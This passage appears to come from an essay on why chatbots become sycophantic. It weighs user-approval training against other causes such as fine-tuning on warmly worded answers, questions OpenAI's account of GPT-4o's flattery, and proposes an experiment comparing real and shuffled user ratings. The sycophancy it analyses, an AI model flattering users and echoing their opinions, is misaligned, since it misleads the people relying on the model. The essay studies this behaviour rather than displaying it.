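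Developers can also produce a sycophantic chatbot without any approval signal. Ibrahim and colleagues did it by fine-tuning models on warmly worded answers, and OLMo 3 began to side with users' opinions much more often during a training stage that normally rewards answers a program can check. GPT-4o was already too flattering before the April signal existed. Approval may have been the easiest cause to name because researchers had been naming it for years and nobody outside OpenAI could check the explanation.

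OpenAI's testimony may also be less of an admission than it appears. Yang and colleagues point out that blaming preference training tends to make users' tastes the source of the problem, when developers choose the data and benefit from the extra engagement. A company can more comfortably say that it listened too closely to its users than that it wrote poor example answers. However, OpenAI also admitted mistakes of its own, which limits this suspicion.

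A company with thumbs data could test the explanation directly. It could train one copy of a model on users' real ratings and another on the same ratings shuffled at random among the answers, which would remove only the link between an answer and its rating. The first copy should become more sycophantic than the second if approval causes sycophancy, but the two should be about equally sycophantic if the cause is the example answers or the extra training. No user would have to talk to either copy, because the company already has the ratings and could test both copies on fixed prompts.
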